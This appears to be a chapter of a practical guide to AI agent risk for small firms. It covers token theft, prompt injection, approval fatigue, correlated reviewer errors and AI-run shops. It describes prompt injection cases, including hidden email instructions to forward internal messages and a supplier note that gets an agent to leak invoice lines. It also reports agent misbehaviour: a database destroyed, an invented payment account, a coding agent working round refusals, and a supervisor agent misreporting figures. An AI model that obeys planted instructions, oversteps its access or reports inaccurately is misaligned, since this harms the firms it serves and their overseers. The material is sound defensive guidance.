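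A copy outside the host also protects against trouble at the host. *Incident Report* (Cooper, Saraceno and colleagues, 2026) disclosed that outsiders broke into Railway in October 2026 and decrypted settings that customers had stored in up to about 100,000 workspaces. Such settings often include passwords, so a firm should not keep the only password to its outside backups there.

Having backups does not guarantee a full recovery. Antipov (2026) reports in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* that in July 2026 an agent running Claude Opus 5 mistook a live database for a test one and destroyed it, and that the backups restored only part of the data. Railway recommends that customers regularly test their backups by restoring a dump into an empty test database, comparing the number of records with the live one and checking a few recent entries. It also advises recording how long the restoration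 took and how old the dump was. If the drill takes three hours with a dump from the previous night, the firm can expect to lose up to a day's records and at least three hours of work. A car rental firm could then decide whether to print each morning's bookings so that staff can hand over cars while the database is down.

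## Stolen or misdirected access: the Salesloft Drift thefts

Restoring a backup does not undo the theft of data. In August 2025, thieves copied customer data from companies that used Drift, an AI chat product from the software company Salesloft. Companies used Drift to talk to visitors on their websites, and many connected it to Salesforce, where they kept their customer records. Drift stored an access token for each connection. The thieves stole the tokens from Drift and used them to read the companies' Salesforce accounts directly, without having to deceive the chat agent or any of the companies' employees.

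### From Salesloft's code to its customers' data

According to security notices on Clari/Salesloft's *Trust Center*, between March and June 2025 an intruder used Salesloft's account on GitHub, a site where companies store program code, to download code and add a guest user. The intruder then entered Drift's cloud system and took the tokens. CyberScoop reported that, as of September, Salesloft had not explained how the intruder got into the GitHub account.

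Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*, describe the thefts for Google's threat intelligence team. Their report and the companies' notices give this sequence:

- **August 8 to 18:** The thieves exported data from Salesforce accounts. On August 9 they also read email in a very small number of Google accounts connected to a feature called Drift Email.
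- **August 20:** Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's access and refresh tokens for Salesforce.
- **August 23:** Some customers, including Cloudflare and Workday, learned of the problem.
- **August 28:** Google warned that the thieves had stolen other tokens too, and told customers to treat every token connected to Drift as compromised.
- **September 5 to 16:** Salesloft took Drift offline to secure it.

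Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organizations. The thieves took details of customers, sales and users, along with the text of support cases. They then searched this material for passwords and keys to other services. Larsen and colleagues think finding these was the thieves' main aim.

The breach also exposed data outside Salesforce, although Salesloft had first assured customers who did not connect Drift to Salesforce that they were unaffected. The software company Elastic found its Salesforce data untouched but one email account exposed through Drift Email. After a break-in at a supplier, a customer should therefore check everything it ever connected to that supplier, whatever the supplier first reports.

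### Standing access

Cloudflare (2025), which provides network and security services to websites, gives the fullest account from a victim. A thief logged in to its Salesforce account with Drift's credential on August 12 and spent several days exploring. On August 17, the thief copied the text of Cloudflare's support cases in just over three minutes, then deleted the record of the export job. Cloudflare reconstructed the theft from other logs, but only after Salesforce and Salesloft alerted it six days later. It found 104 access tokens for its own services in the copied text, since customers sometimes paste tokens into support messages. It replaced them all and saw no sign that anyone had misused them.

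At Choice Escrow, the virus was on the firm's own computer. In the Drift thefts, the thieves stole access tokens from a Cloudflare supplier. Cloudflare had given the supplier standing access, which continues without anyone approving each use, so the thieves did not need a Cloudflare employee to open a bad attachment or reveal a password. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, points out that tokens bypass a second login check, so one would not have helped. Cloudflare still accepted responsibility for choosing the tool.

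A five-person firm is in the same position if it connects an outside company's AI agent to its email and accounting software. The owner cannot inspect that company's security. A thief who steals the agent's access token could copy all the data the token can reach long before the next review.

Cloudflare had a chance to catch the thief earlier. The main export came more than four days after the first login, although the thief took some case data in between. Salesloft says that genuine Drift traffic comes only from a known set of internet addresses, so a login from any other address was a warning sign. Cloudflare has its own security team but did not act on the sign in time. A small firm's owner is even less likely to find such a login by reading logs, so automatically blocking all other addresses is more realistic.

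### Where a token works

Okta, which sells login systems to businesses, had connected Drift to Salesforce but allowed access only from internet addresses it had authorized. Okta reports in *The Salesloft incident* (2025) that its logs showed attempts to use a stolen Drift token on one of its Salesforce accounts. The attempts failed because they came from an unauthorized address. Okta calls the address restriction the most important control in preventing the breach.

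This account comes from Okta, which sells related security products, but it fits Google's findings. Okta compared the attempts with the addresses Google had published and concluded that the same thieves had targeted it.

Reports about other companies allow a rough comparison. The security company Sophos (2025) published a notice covering itself and its subsidiary Secureworks, and the news site BeyondMachines describes what happened at SpyCloud, a former Drift customer.

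| Organization | Connection to Drift | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| Cloudflare | Drift connected to Salesforce | Thieves copied support cases |
| SpyCloud | Former customer | Thieves could read customer records in Salesforce |
| Elastic | Drift Email connected to an email account | One email account exposed |
| Okta | Drift connected to Salesforce, but only from approved addresses | Attempts failed |
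| Sophos | Used Drift without connecting it to Salesforce | Salesforce data not affected |
| Secureworks | Removed Drift and its connections in April 2025 | No loss reported |

Six companies are too few to measure how well each precaution works, but a stolen token is useless if the connection no longer exists or if the service refuses requests from the thief's IP address.

A small firm cannot always restrict a connection to known IP addresses, because many software companies do not offer the option, Okta notes. CyberScoop reports that few businesses use it for connections between programs, because setup is laborious and needs every supplier's help. But Drift's addresses were available before the attack, according to Okta's *First Drift, now Gainsight* (2025), and Salesforce could enforce the limit. A firm with one important connection could ask the supplier for its addresses, enter them,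 and update the list when the supplier changes its servers.

The limit also would not stop a thief who sends requests from the supplier's own servers, and the Drift thieves had been inside Drift's cloud system. Okta also recommends tokens tied to the program that requested them. A thief can't use such a token on another machine without stealing a separate secret key, but both the supplier and the service have to support the method.

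### Prompt injection

An outsider can misuse a token without stealing it if the agent that holds it follows the outsider's instructions. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its models Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 gives an example of prompt injection in which an attacker sends an email with hidden instructions for the agent to forward the last month of internal messages. The owner asks the agent to summarize the inbox, and if the attack works, the agent forwards the messages as though the owner had requested it.

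Okta's address restriction would not stop this, because the request comes from the real agent at its usual address, with a valid token. An attacker does not always need hidden text, either. Customers of a shop run by an AI agent talked it into discounts in ordinary conversation.

An AI agent is dangerous when it can read messages from strangers, access private data and also send data out, because it may follow instructions in an attacker's message and send the attacker that data. A five-person firm's agent may well have all three abilities, since it reads the inbox, can open the customer list and answers email.

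Taking away any one of them blocks this kind of theft. A stranger can't instruct an agent that works on the customer list but never reads outside text. An agent that reads the inbox but can't open the customer list has little to leak beyond the inbox itself. If the agent can only write drafts, the owner has a chance to notice a strange recipient before anything is sent. "Sending" has to include web forms, shared folders and any tool that contacts an outside website, or the agent can still pass on data.

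Using two agents helps only if the firm keeps them apart. Suppose one reads the inbox, and the other has the customer list and can send email. If the first passes the text of messages to the second, it also passes on any instructions an attacker planted in them. Separating these three abilities does not protect money or files, so the firm still needs payment limits and backups.

### How often current models resist

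AI companies train their models to ignore planted instructions, and the best models have improved a great deal. Anthropic's September 2026 system card reports a test by the security company Gray Swan, with 1,804 attacks in 37 scenarios. An attacker succeeded 0.1% of the time against Fable 5.1 with one attempt and 1.0% with 15. Within 15 attempts, an attacker succeeded 9.2% of the time against the best competing model, Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash, and between 24% and 53% of the time against most others.

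If an attacker made 15 such attempts on each of 1,000 firms, the attacks would succeed at about 10 firms if all of them used Fable 5.1, 92 if they used Gemini 3.7 Flash, and 240 to 530 with most of the other models. Real numbers could be much lower, because Gray Swan selected attacks that had worked on several models, or higher if an attack were designed for one firm's agent. The comparison between companies is also inexact, because Anthropic's safety filters sent 23% of the Fable 5.1 runs to an older model, and the other companies' models may or may not have had extra protection.

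The results also depend on what the attacker wants. *On Task, Off Track* (2026) compared attacks aimed at a fixed goal with attacks aimed at a wrong result close to the agent's real task. In one set of tests, fixed-goal attacks succeeded within three attempts 1.5% of the time against Claude Opus 5 and 2.3% against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Attacks aimed at a nearby wrong result succeeded 7.5% and 32.4% of the time. In an office, such an attack might make an agent pay the right supplier the wrong amount, which is harder to notice than a transfer to an unfamiliar foreign account. Attacks that sought a harmful result close to the task succeeded less often, in 2.8% and 5.7% of cases.

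*INFUSE* (2026) found that attacks compromised the agent 19.6% of the time on average, across a group that included several older models. Newer models were not always safer, and GPT-5 was compromised more often than the smaller GPT-5-Nano. An owner should therefore look up the results for the particular model rather than assume that the latest or most expensive one is the most resistant.

Low success rates for known attacks may not last. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) reports that under 1% of attacks written by people succeed against recent Gemini models and some Claude models, but that more capable automated attackers still succeed against models once considered robust. In an earlier public competition with 464 participants and more than 272,000 attempts, attacks succeeded against all 13 models, according to Dziemian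 (2026) of Gray Swan. NIST, the US standards agency, found that attacks developed against the more resistant models in the competition were particularly likely to work on weaker ones. A firm that picks a cheap, less resistant model may therefore be exposed to attacks developed against other models.

Some suppliers add protection around the model. Anthropic, for example, scans material for planted instructions before the model acts on it, and its coding product can also block dangerous actions, so an attack has to get past both checks. These defenses are worth having, but they do not lower the maximum loss.

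### Reducing what an outsider can reach

The easiest step for a small customer is to remove connections it no longer uses. Ending a subscription may not remove them. SpyCloud was no longer a Drift customer when the theft happened, but it still had to end token access and deactivate remaining connections afterward. An owner should check the list of connected apps in the email, accounting and customer-record services and remove any that nobody can explain. For a firm with a dozen connections, this might take an hour every three months.

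For the connections that remain, read-only access prevents an agent from changing or deleting records, as the token at PocketOS allowed it to do. But read-only access would not have stopped the Drift thefts, because copying data requires only permission to read, so the owner also has to limit which records the agent can read. A chat agent that books appointments needs the calendar and perhaps customers' names, but not five years of complaints. If the service offers only full access, the firm can give the agent a separate copy of the fields it needs.

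Keeping less data within an agent's reach limits what a thief can steal, even when the agent's permissions are crude. Suppose a firm receives 100 support messages a month and keeps them for ten years. A thief with the agent's token can copy 12,000 messages. If the firm moves messages older than three months to storage the agent can't open, the thief gets about 300. Those messages should not contain passwords or keys. *Salesloft Drift supply chain attack leads to widespread data theft*, by the law firm McDermott Will & Schulte, advises against sending them through ordinary support channels. It also recommends that accounts payable staff confirm suppliers' payment instructions, since stolen business correspondence could help a criminal write a convincing false invoice.

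Finally, the owner should practice cutting the agent off. When Workday, a business software company, learned of the thefts, it disconnected Drift, invalidated its tokens and began removing related connections. A small firm can rehearse this whenever it pauses the agent so that a person can take over its work:

1. Revoke the agent's access in each connected service. The supplier's own settings page may be offline, as Drift's was.
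2. Replace any password or key the agent could read, starting with those for the bank and email.
3. Ask the agent to open a recent invoice. If it still can, some access remains.
4. Check each service's login history for unfamiliar addresses, and save a copy before it expires.

The first step matters most for keys the firm created itself. Salesloft could cancel the tokens customers had granted through a "connect your account" button, but customers who had pasted in their own keys had to revoke them themselves at each service. The owner should keep a list of those keys where the agent cannot read it, and the name of a second person who can revoke them when the owner is away.

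## Owner approval of each action: what users of coding agents do

Revoking an agent's access helps only after someone has noticed a problem, and in a small office that is usually the owner. A bookkeeper might give the owner 15 payments a week to review. An agent that also answers email, updates customer records and files documents could easily take 400 actions a week, and many agents can be set to ask permission before each one. Most of the evidence on how people handle these requests comes from programmers, who were among the first to use agents heavily.

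### Approval rates in Claude Code

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked its user before running a command or changing a file. Users accepted 93% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Anthropic's later post *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) put the figure at 97% in August.

Anthropic suspects approval fatigue, in which people see so many requests that they stop paying attention. The approval rate alone cannot establish this. If 3 of 100 requests are dangerous, a careful user who refuses exactly those three approves 97%. A user who refuses three at random also approves 97%, but probably lets all the dangerous ones through.

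Users rejected 39% of the plans Claude Code proposed, compared with 3% of its requests to approve a single action. Some probably just wanted a different approach, but they had at least read the plan.

Many users stop answering approval requests. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) followed people who had signed up for Claude Code since September 2025. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns (stretches when it works on its own), compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic concludes that experienced users had switched from approving each step to watching the agent and stepping in when needed.

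The data cannot show whether users stepped in soon enough or whether the requests they approved were sound. The data also come from one company's product and mostly concern software, which a user can test before relying on it, but an owner can't test a payment that way.

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, surveyed software practitioners, 107 of whom answered questions about permissions. About 48% said they read permission requests carefully, 34% skimmed them and 21% approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time, and the real share is probably higher, since people tend to overrate their own diligence.

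### A planted dangerous command

To measure how closely users check permission requests, researchers need to include one they know is bad. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study, without telling them which behavior it was measuring. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. About 17% refused when the command appeared early in a session, compared with about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

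The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful than an owner with a real bank account. Those who had already answered 50 requests may have been quick to click from the start. Anthropic published the result to justify replacing manual approval with an automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. But even if people guarding their own files were three times as attentive as the testers, they would still approve more than half of the dangerous commands.

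Inattention is only part of the problem. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, the user had turned on automatic approval. In 31 cases, including some of those 80, the request showed a command but not its effect on the files, so even a careful reader might not have known what the command would do.

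### Doctors and drug alerts

Medicine has studied this problem for longer, and with better information about which decisions were right. Prescribing software warns a doctor when, for example, two drugs may interact, and the doctor can override the warning. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* covered 24,849 such alerts between 2009 and 2011 at primary care practices affiliated with two Harvard teaching hospitals. Doctors accepted 40% of the alerts. Reviewers checked 496 overrides by the 62 prescribers who overrode most often, and judged 68% of those overrides appropriate. Most of the rest exposed patients to real dangers, including sharp falls in blood pressure.

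Overrides of another kind of alert were much less often appropriate. In *Understanding physicians’ behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients*, prescribers overrode 78% of 4,120 kidney-related warnings, and reviewers judged only 29% of a sample of 289 overrides appropriate. The two override rates, 60% and 78%, don't show how much the quality of the decisions differed, so Claude Code's 97% is not enough to judge how good its users' decisions are.

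The kidney study also found that prescribers who had seen more than 20 of the warnings overrode 90.5% of them, compared with an average of 70% for the rest. This suggests fatigue, but these prescribers may also have treated more patients with kidney disease and known better when a warning didn't apply. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes overload from too much work and desensitization from seeing the same alert repeatedly as possible causes of fatigue. More time or fewer tasks would help an overloaded owner, but a desensitized owner could have plenty of time and still approve the fortieth identical request without reading it.

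Ignoring alerts can be sensible when few of them matter. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses* examined 382 hospital alerts for frequently overridden drugs and found that only 7.3% were clinically relevant. The share of permission requests that matter is likely to be even smaller, because drug software warns about suspected problems, while an agent set to ask about everything also asks about routine work.

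### Owners who are not programmers

Programmers can at least read the commands they approve. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* argues that an office worker without technical training shouldn't be expected to judge those commands and recommends fixed limits on what the agent can reach.

Even when requests are written in plain language, people approve many actions that their tasks don't require. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise an agent through a simulated day of email, travel, purchases and files. Of the agent's 18 actions, 11 were necessary for the assigned tasks and 7 went beyond them. One group of 34 people approved or refused each action individually. They averaged about eight seconds per action and approved 96 of the 238 unrequested actions,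 or 40%. About a third let the agent permanently delete an old work timesheet, and the same number let it read recent bank transactions.

Another group first set a standing rule of "allow," "ask" or "never" for each of four categories, such as spending money. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions that the agent asked about. This group blocked about 20 percentage points less overreach than the first, yet felt no less in control. An owner who chooses "ask" for everything still has to decide on each action later, when they are busier.

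The simulation put no real money at risk, and some of the unrequested actions were harmless. Most people let the agent phone the airport to confirm a flight, which they may have found helpful. But 11 of the 34 in the first group also let it buy a $25 lounge pass they hadn't asked for.

### Checking 20 of 400 actions

An owner who can't read everything might check a random sample after the work is done. Suppose the agent takes 400 actions in a week and the owner checks 20. If exactly one action was bad, the chance that it is in the sample is 20 ÷ 400, or 5%. If ten were bad, the chance that the sample contains at least one of them is:

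1 − (380/400 × 379/399 × … × 371/391) = about 40%

Each fraction is the chance that the next bad action is also among the 380 the owner doesn't check. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one of the ten bad actions, the owner would have to check just over 100.

These figures assume that the owner recognizes every bad action they review. At the 60% success rate of the people in Yan's study who judged every action, the chance of catching at least one bad action falls to 3% if there is one and about 26% if there are ten.

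Sampling works better against a recurring fault than against a single one. If the agent makes one bad $1,200 payment every week, and the owner always recognizes a bad payment on review, a 5% sample will catch one after 20 weeks on average. By then the firm will have lost $24,000. A single bad wire for $24,000 would cost the same, but the owner would have only a 5% chance of seeing it in the sample.

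Checking every payment to a new payee is a much better use of the owner's time than checking a random sample of actions. Suppose 15 of the week's 400 actions are supplier payments, and two of those go to a supplier the firm has never paid or to an account number that has changed. The owner phones both suppliers before the money leaves, as when adding a name to the bank's approved payee list. This might take 20 minutes. The owner would always see the first Harbor Office Supply invoice, whereas a random sample of 20 actions would have a 1 in 20 chance of including it.

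Targeted review misses problems that its rules don't cover. For example, a check for new payees would not catch an agent paying a familiar supplier $48,000 for a $4,800 invoice. The owner therefore needs a few other triggers for review, such as a payment well above that supplier's usual amount, a deletion, an export of customer data, or a change to the agent's own permissions. Reviewing a small random sample of the remaining actions is still worthwhile because it can reveal problems nobody thought to write a rule for.

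### What the request shows

An owner can also make each remaining request easier to judge. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the auditor only the totals. Instructions planted in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the individual invoice lines into a file, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name is ordinary, so the request looks fine to anyone who doesn't know how the agent made the file.

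They tested four ways of presenting such requests on 80 volunteers, 20 for each. Every volunteer made 12 decisions, half of them about unsafe requests. The last column below uses the median time per decision to estimate the weekly time spent on decisions for an agent that takes 400 actions a week.

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision | Time for 400 decisions |
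|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds | 1.8 hours |
| Description and exact details | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds | 2.6 hours |
| Exact details, the user's original instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds | 4.3 hours |
| The same facts, with the consequence stated plainly | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds | 3.7 hours |

People clearly approved fewer unsafe requests when they had more information. The advantage of the plain statement over the full log is less certain. It was about 8 percentage points after adjustment, with a range from 20 points better to 4 points worse. Even with the best presentation, people approved nearly a quarter of the unsafe requests, so a well-presented request cannot replace a payment cap.

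A request that reads "Allow payment?" doesn't give the owner of a small firm enough information to decide. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) finds this weakness in some commercial agents. A better request would state that the agent is trying to send $4,800 to Harbor Office Supply, that the firm has never paid this account, and that nobody has recorded a delivery. These facts should come from the bank and the accounting software, because the agent may have misread the invoice.

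The table also shows why the owner should get few approval requests. Nobody at a five-person firm will spend four hours a week on approvals for long. Anthropic cut permission requests by 84% when it let Claude Code work freely inside a sandbox, a closed-off part of the computer with limited access to files and the internet. An office could similarly let the agent edit drafts in one backed-up folder and require approval only when something leaves the folder. The owner can review bills in one weekly list of payees, amounts and account numbers, which is closer to the plans that Claude Code users actually read. The owner should then personally release the payments at the bank, because the agent could still depart from a list approved in a chat.

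The reviewer also has to know which transactions are normal, as Dixon's city clerk did. An owner who has left the books to an agent for two years may no longer know what the firm usually pays for printing. Taking over the agent's work from time to time keeps that knowledge current.

### Logs the agent cannot edit

Review after the fact depends on an action log, a record of what the agent did, when, with which login and with what result. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 58% of respondents wanted lasting records of this kind. Hossain and colleagues' system records the commands the agent issues rather than its description of them. Anthropic's automated check also leaves out the agent's explanations, so that the agent cannot use them to win approval. An owner can likewise look at the record of a payment before reading the agent's reasons for it.

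The agent must not be able to change or delete the log. The bank's list of payments already meets this condition. Email, accounting and file-storage services often keep activity histories too, but an agent with an administrator's login may be able to turn off these histories or shorten how long they are kept. The owner should keep the administrator's login and give the agent its own ordinary login, which also lets the owner tell the agent's actions from the staff's.

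A log is especially useful after a refusal. One programmer interviewed by Salerno and colleagues turned down several requests from a coding agent. The agent eventually stopped asking but kept working, and he could not tell whether its new approach respected his refusals. After refusing a payment, an owner should check the log to see whether the same amount was paid another way.

Even a complete log lists a hijacked agent's actions as authorized, so the owner still has to notice when a recipient makes no sense.

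### What frequent requests can teach

It can be reasonable to approve every action at first, because the owner learns how the agent handles refunds, which suppliers it confuses and when it takes shortcuts. Experienced Claude Code users interrupt the agent more often, which fits this view. Anthropic suggests that they may have developed better instincts for when to step in, but they may also have been giving the agent harder work, which needs more correction. Anthropic opposes rules that would require people to approve every action, arguing that they add friction without necessarily making anyone safer. Anthropic sells agents, so it has a commercial interest in the question, but its experiment with the planted command supports its argument.

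Most of what an owner learns from approving actions would come during a trial period. Approving all 400 weekly actions for two weeks would take about 3.6 hours at 16 seconds each. The owner could then require approval only for new payees, large amounts and deletions. A new model or a new permission would justify another trial, since the agent may behave differently.

Choosing which approval requests to drop takes some care. Yan suggests that software could notice repeated approvals for the same recipient and offer a narrow standing permission, which the user would have to confirm. Salerno and colleagues caution that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue or a deadline. It is safer to make this choice while reviewing how past actions turned out than while a request is waiting.

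A clean trial is also weaker evidence than it seems. If the owner carefully checks 800 actions and finds nothing wrong, the true rate of bad actions could still be as high as about 1 in 270, at the usual 95% confidence level. For an agent that takes 400 actions a week, that rate would mean about three bad actions every two weeks.

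## Shops run by an AI agent: Project Vend and Andon Market

An owner who cannot read 400 requests a week could have a second AI agent read them. Anthropic tried something similar in a small shop in its San Francisco office, where one agent dealt with customers and another had to approve its financial decisions. Anthropic's partner in the project, the startup Andon Labs, has since put an agent in charge of a real store with human employees. The two companies set up these shops to learn where agents fail, so they watched the agents more closely than most owners would.

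### A supervisor for the shopkeeper

The office shop began in 2025 as a small refrigerator, some baskets and an iPad for checkout. Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes the first phase, which lasted about a month. An agent named Claudius, running on Claude Sonnet 3.7, chose the stock, set the prices and talked to customers, who were Anthropic staff.

The shop lost money. Customers talked Claudius into giving them discount codes and free items, and it sold metal cubes for less than it had paid for them. For a time it told people to send payments to a Venmo account it had made up. After an employee questioned offering a 25% staff discount when nearly all the customers were staff, Claudius announced a plan to eliminate discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

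In the second phase, described in Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), Claudius ran on Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5, with better tools, and the business expanded to New York and London. Anthropic also added a supervising agent named Seymour Cash, which it called the CEO. Seymour set sales targets and told Claudius that every financial decision needed Seymour's approval. Claudius still made the sales but nominally could no longer authorize discounts.

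After Seymour arrived, the number of discounts fell by about 80% and free items by half, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled. Seymour refused more than 100 requests to treat customers leniently but approved about eight times as many. That is an approval rate of about 89%, slightly below the rate at which people approve Claude Code's requests.

Both of these cost a shop more than a discount does. Suppose an item costs the shop $12 and sells for $20. A 20% discount gives up $4 and leaves a $4 profit, while a full refund gives up all $20. A shop that gives 100 such discounts and 10 refunds a month gives up $600. If it cuts discounts by 80%, to 20, but triples refunds to 30, it gives up $680. Anthropic did not publish the dollar amounts, so the real total may have risen or fallen. A similar pattern appeared in the Indonesian road projects, where audited officials stole less but gave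 more jobs to their relatives.

Anthropic concluded that the shop may have started making money despite its supervisor, the CEO. Even the fall in discounts is weak evidence that the supervisor helped, because the model, tools and instructions changed during the same months, and customers were growing tired of asking for deals. A proper test would have compared similar shops running at the same time, some with a supervisor and some without.

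Seymour was also a poor example of an independent reviewer. It had a revenue target of $15,000 for the quarter, and an instruction to raise revenue conflicts with an instruction to turn customers down. Its reports also contained mistakes. One message put revenue so far at $2,649.20 and the remaining gap at $12,287.25, which is $63.55 too little. The two agents shared a chat channel, and Anthropic's staff sometimes found in the morning that the agents had spent the night exchanging messages about "eternal transcendence." Each agent's messages became part of the text the other worked from, so errors or odd behavior in one could easily spread to the other.

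### When two reviewers miss the same request

Anthropic says Seymour failed because both agents ran on the same model and so shared many blind spots. For example, an engineer asked the shop to agree to a fixed price for a large quantity of onions in January. Seymour drew up terms for 400 pounds at $0.65 a pound, or $260, under which the shop would pay the difference if the market price rose and collect it if the price fell. Neither agent saw a problem until another employee told them about the Onion Futures Act, a 1958 US law that bans such contracts. Seymour then canceled the plan.

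Statisticians call this correlated error, meaning that one reviewer is more likely to be wrong when the other is wrong. The share of bad requests that get past two reviewers is:

share that passes = first reviewer's miss rate × second reviewer's miss rate on what the first one missed

Suppose 1,000 bad requests go to two reviewers, each of which misses 10% when tested alone.

| | Independent errors | Correlated errors |
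|---|---|---|
| Bad requests the first reviewer misses | 100 | 100 |
| Of those, the second also misses | 10 (10%) | 60 (60%) |
| Of the 900 the first catches, the second misses | 90 | 40 |
| Second reviewer's misses in total | 100 | 100 |
| Share that gets past both | 1% | 6% |

An owner who multiplies the two 10% miss rates expects 10 bad requests to get through, but 60 do when the agents' errors are correlated. The second reviewer still stops 40 of the 100 requests that the first one missed, but the owner expected it to stop 90. Testing each agent separately would not reveal the problem, because the second reviewer misses 100 requests in both columns. The owner would have to collect requests that the first agent wrongly approved and see how many of them the second one refuses.

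A second reviewer also refuses some good requests. If 380 of a week's 400 requests are good and each reviewer wrongly refuses 5% of the good ones, one reviewer holds up 19. If both have to approve and their errors are independent, they hold up about 37, which a person then has to resolve.

The obvious remedy is to use a reviewer from a different company. Research from 2025 suggests that this helps less than one might hope. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues compared more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, two models that both answered wrongly gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. On a question with four choices, chance alone would produce a match a third of the time. Models from the same company had more similar errors, but so did larger and more accurate models, even when different companies had made them. (This 60% is not the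 one in the table. It counts identical answers among the questions that both models got wrong, not how often the second model fails where the first one did.)

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) also found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models improve. When one model graded the work of others, it gave higher scores to models that resembled it. This would be a particular weakness in an agent whose job is to refuse another agent's requests.

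An attack that works on one model can also work on another, as happened in the public prompt injection competition. An attacker can keep trying until a message gets past both reviewers, so the two could fail together more often under attack than in ordinary work. A reviewer model from another company is still better than a second copy of the same model, but an owner can't count it as an independent second approver for a payment the firm could not afford to lose.

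### What helped the office shop more

Anthropic attributes most of the shop's improvement to simpler changes. This is its judgment, since it did not measure their effects separately.

One of the most effective changes was a fixed procedure for answering product requests. In the first phase, Claudius quoted low prices and optimistic delivery dates. In the second, it had to check both with its research tools before replying. Prices went up and customers waited longer, but the quotes were more realistic. Anthropic compares such procedures to institutional memory because they keep new employees from repeating old mistakes.

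Claudius could also now see what the shop had paid for each item in stock, which made it less likely to sell at a loss. Because an agent may fail to use this information, a small firm could also have the checkout software refuse any price below cost, however persuasive the customer is. Another new tool let Claudius collect payment before ordering a special item, which reduced the risk of a customer backing out.

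A third agent, Clothius, took over custom products such as T-shirts and hats, many of which made a decent profit. Anthropic attributes this partly to the clear separation of roles, which let Claudius concentrate on food and drinks. The two agents handled different transactions and neither checked the other, so this was not segregation of duties. Their success supports giving an agent a narrow job, but it provides little evidence about whether agents can supervise each other.

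As in the first phase, Anthropic gave Claudius no way to pay for purchases, so the agent always had to check with a person first. Unlike the new tools and procedures, this restriction left a decision entirely to people. It was also practical, since a small shop places orders far less often than it answers messages.

The agents could still be fooled. During a vote on the supervisor's name, one employee claimed, without evidence, that a whole part of the company had voted for one name. Claudius believed it and eventually announced that a member of staff had been elected the actual CEO. The people running the project had to step in to restore Seymour as CEO. A rule that the CEO must approve every discount gives little protection if the agent asking for approval can be talked into recognizing a new CEO. A firm that uses a reviewing agent should therefore fix the reviewer's identity in the software's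 settings, where neither agent can change it.

Anthropic later let *Wall Street Journal* reporters test both versions of the shop. The reporters got the agent to give away its entire stock, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026).

### A store with $100,000

Andon Market is a larger trial. Andon Labs signed a three-year lease on a shop in San Francisco's Cow Hollow district and told an agent named Luna to open a store there and make a profit. The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human* (2026) reports that Luna got $100,000, a corporate card and internet access. Luna designed the brand, chose the books, candles and games to sell, set the prices and hired the staff. It supervises the store through security cameras, email and a phone line.

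The store does not have the office shop's purchase check. According to *On Running a Real Business*, a post on the store's website written in Luna's name, the agent approved orders and schedule changes without asking a person first. Some of its orders were odd. For example, Luna bought 1,000 toilet seat covers for the staff bathroom and put 999 of them up for sale.

The store opened in April 2026. By late summer its balance had fallen to $61,200, according to Ynetnews' *AI agent put in charge of human workers*. In September, a reporter from the news site SFGATE saw about $60,000 on the screens that display the store's finances, according to an article quoted by Slashdot.

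The $38,800 fall in the balance probably understates what the store has cost. Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* gives the rent as $7,500 a month, or $37,500 over five months. One employee told The Star's *What happens when AI runs a store in San Francisco?* (2026) that he earned $24 an hour. At that wage, keeping one person in the store for 40 hours a week would cost about $20,800 over five months. Rent and that one wage add up to $58,300, and Luna also had to buy stock. Sales are unlikely to have covered the difference, since SFGATE reported that they were far below even the cost of running the AI model. Andon Labs therefore probably pays some of the bills from another account.

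Andon Labs' chief executive, Lukas Petersson, blamed the losses on lenient management and a lack of business sense, Ynetnews reports. The company had never expected a profit, according to The Next Web.

A photograph published on December 2 with KQED's *When Your Boss Is AI (And Can Fire You)* shows $26,247.21 on the store's iPad. This may be the store's balance or another figure, such as total sales. If it is the balance, the store has used up almost three-quarters of its money, and it lost nearly as much in the autumn as in its first five months.

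A fixed budget limits the cash loss, as a small, separate bank account does, but only if the agent's card can't exceed it. The Star's *A real-life Terminator* (2026) describes Luna's card as a corporate credit card, which is capped by its credit limit rather than an account balance. An owner who budgets $5,000 for an agent but gives it a card with a $20,000 limit could lose up to $20,000.

### Obligations beyond the budget

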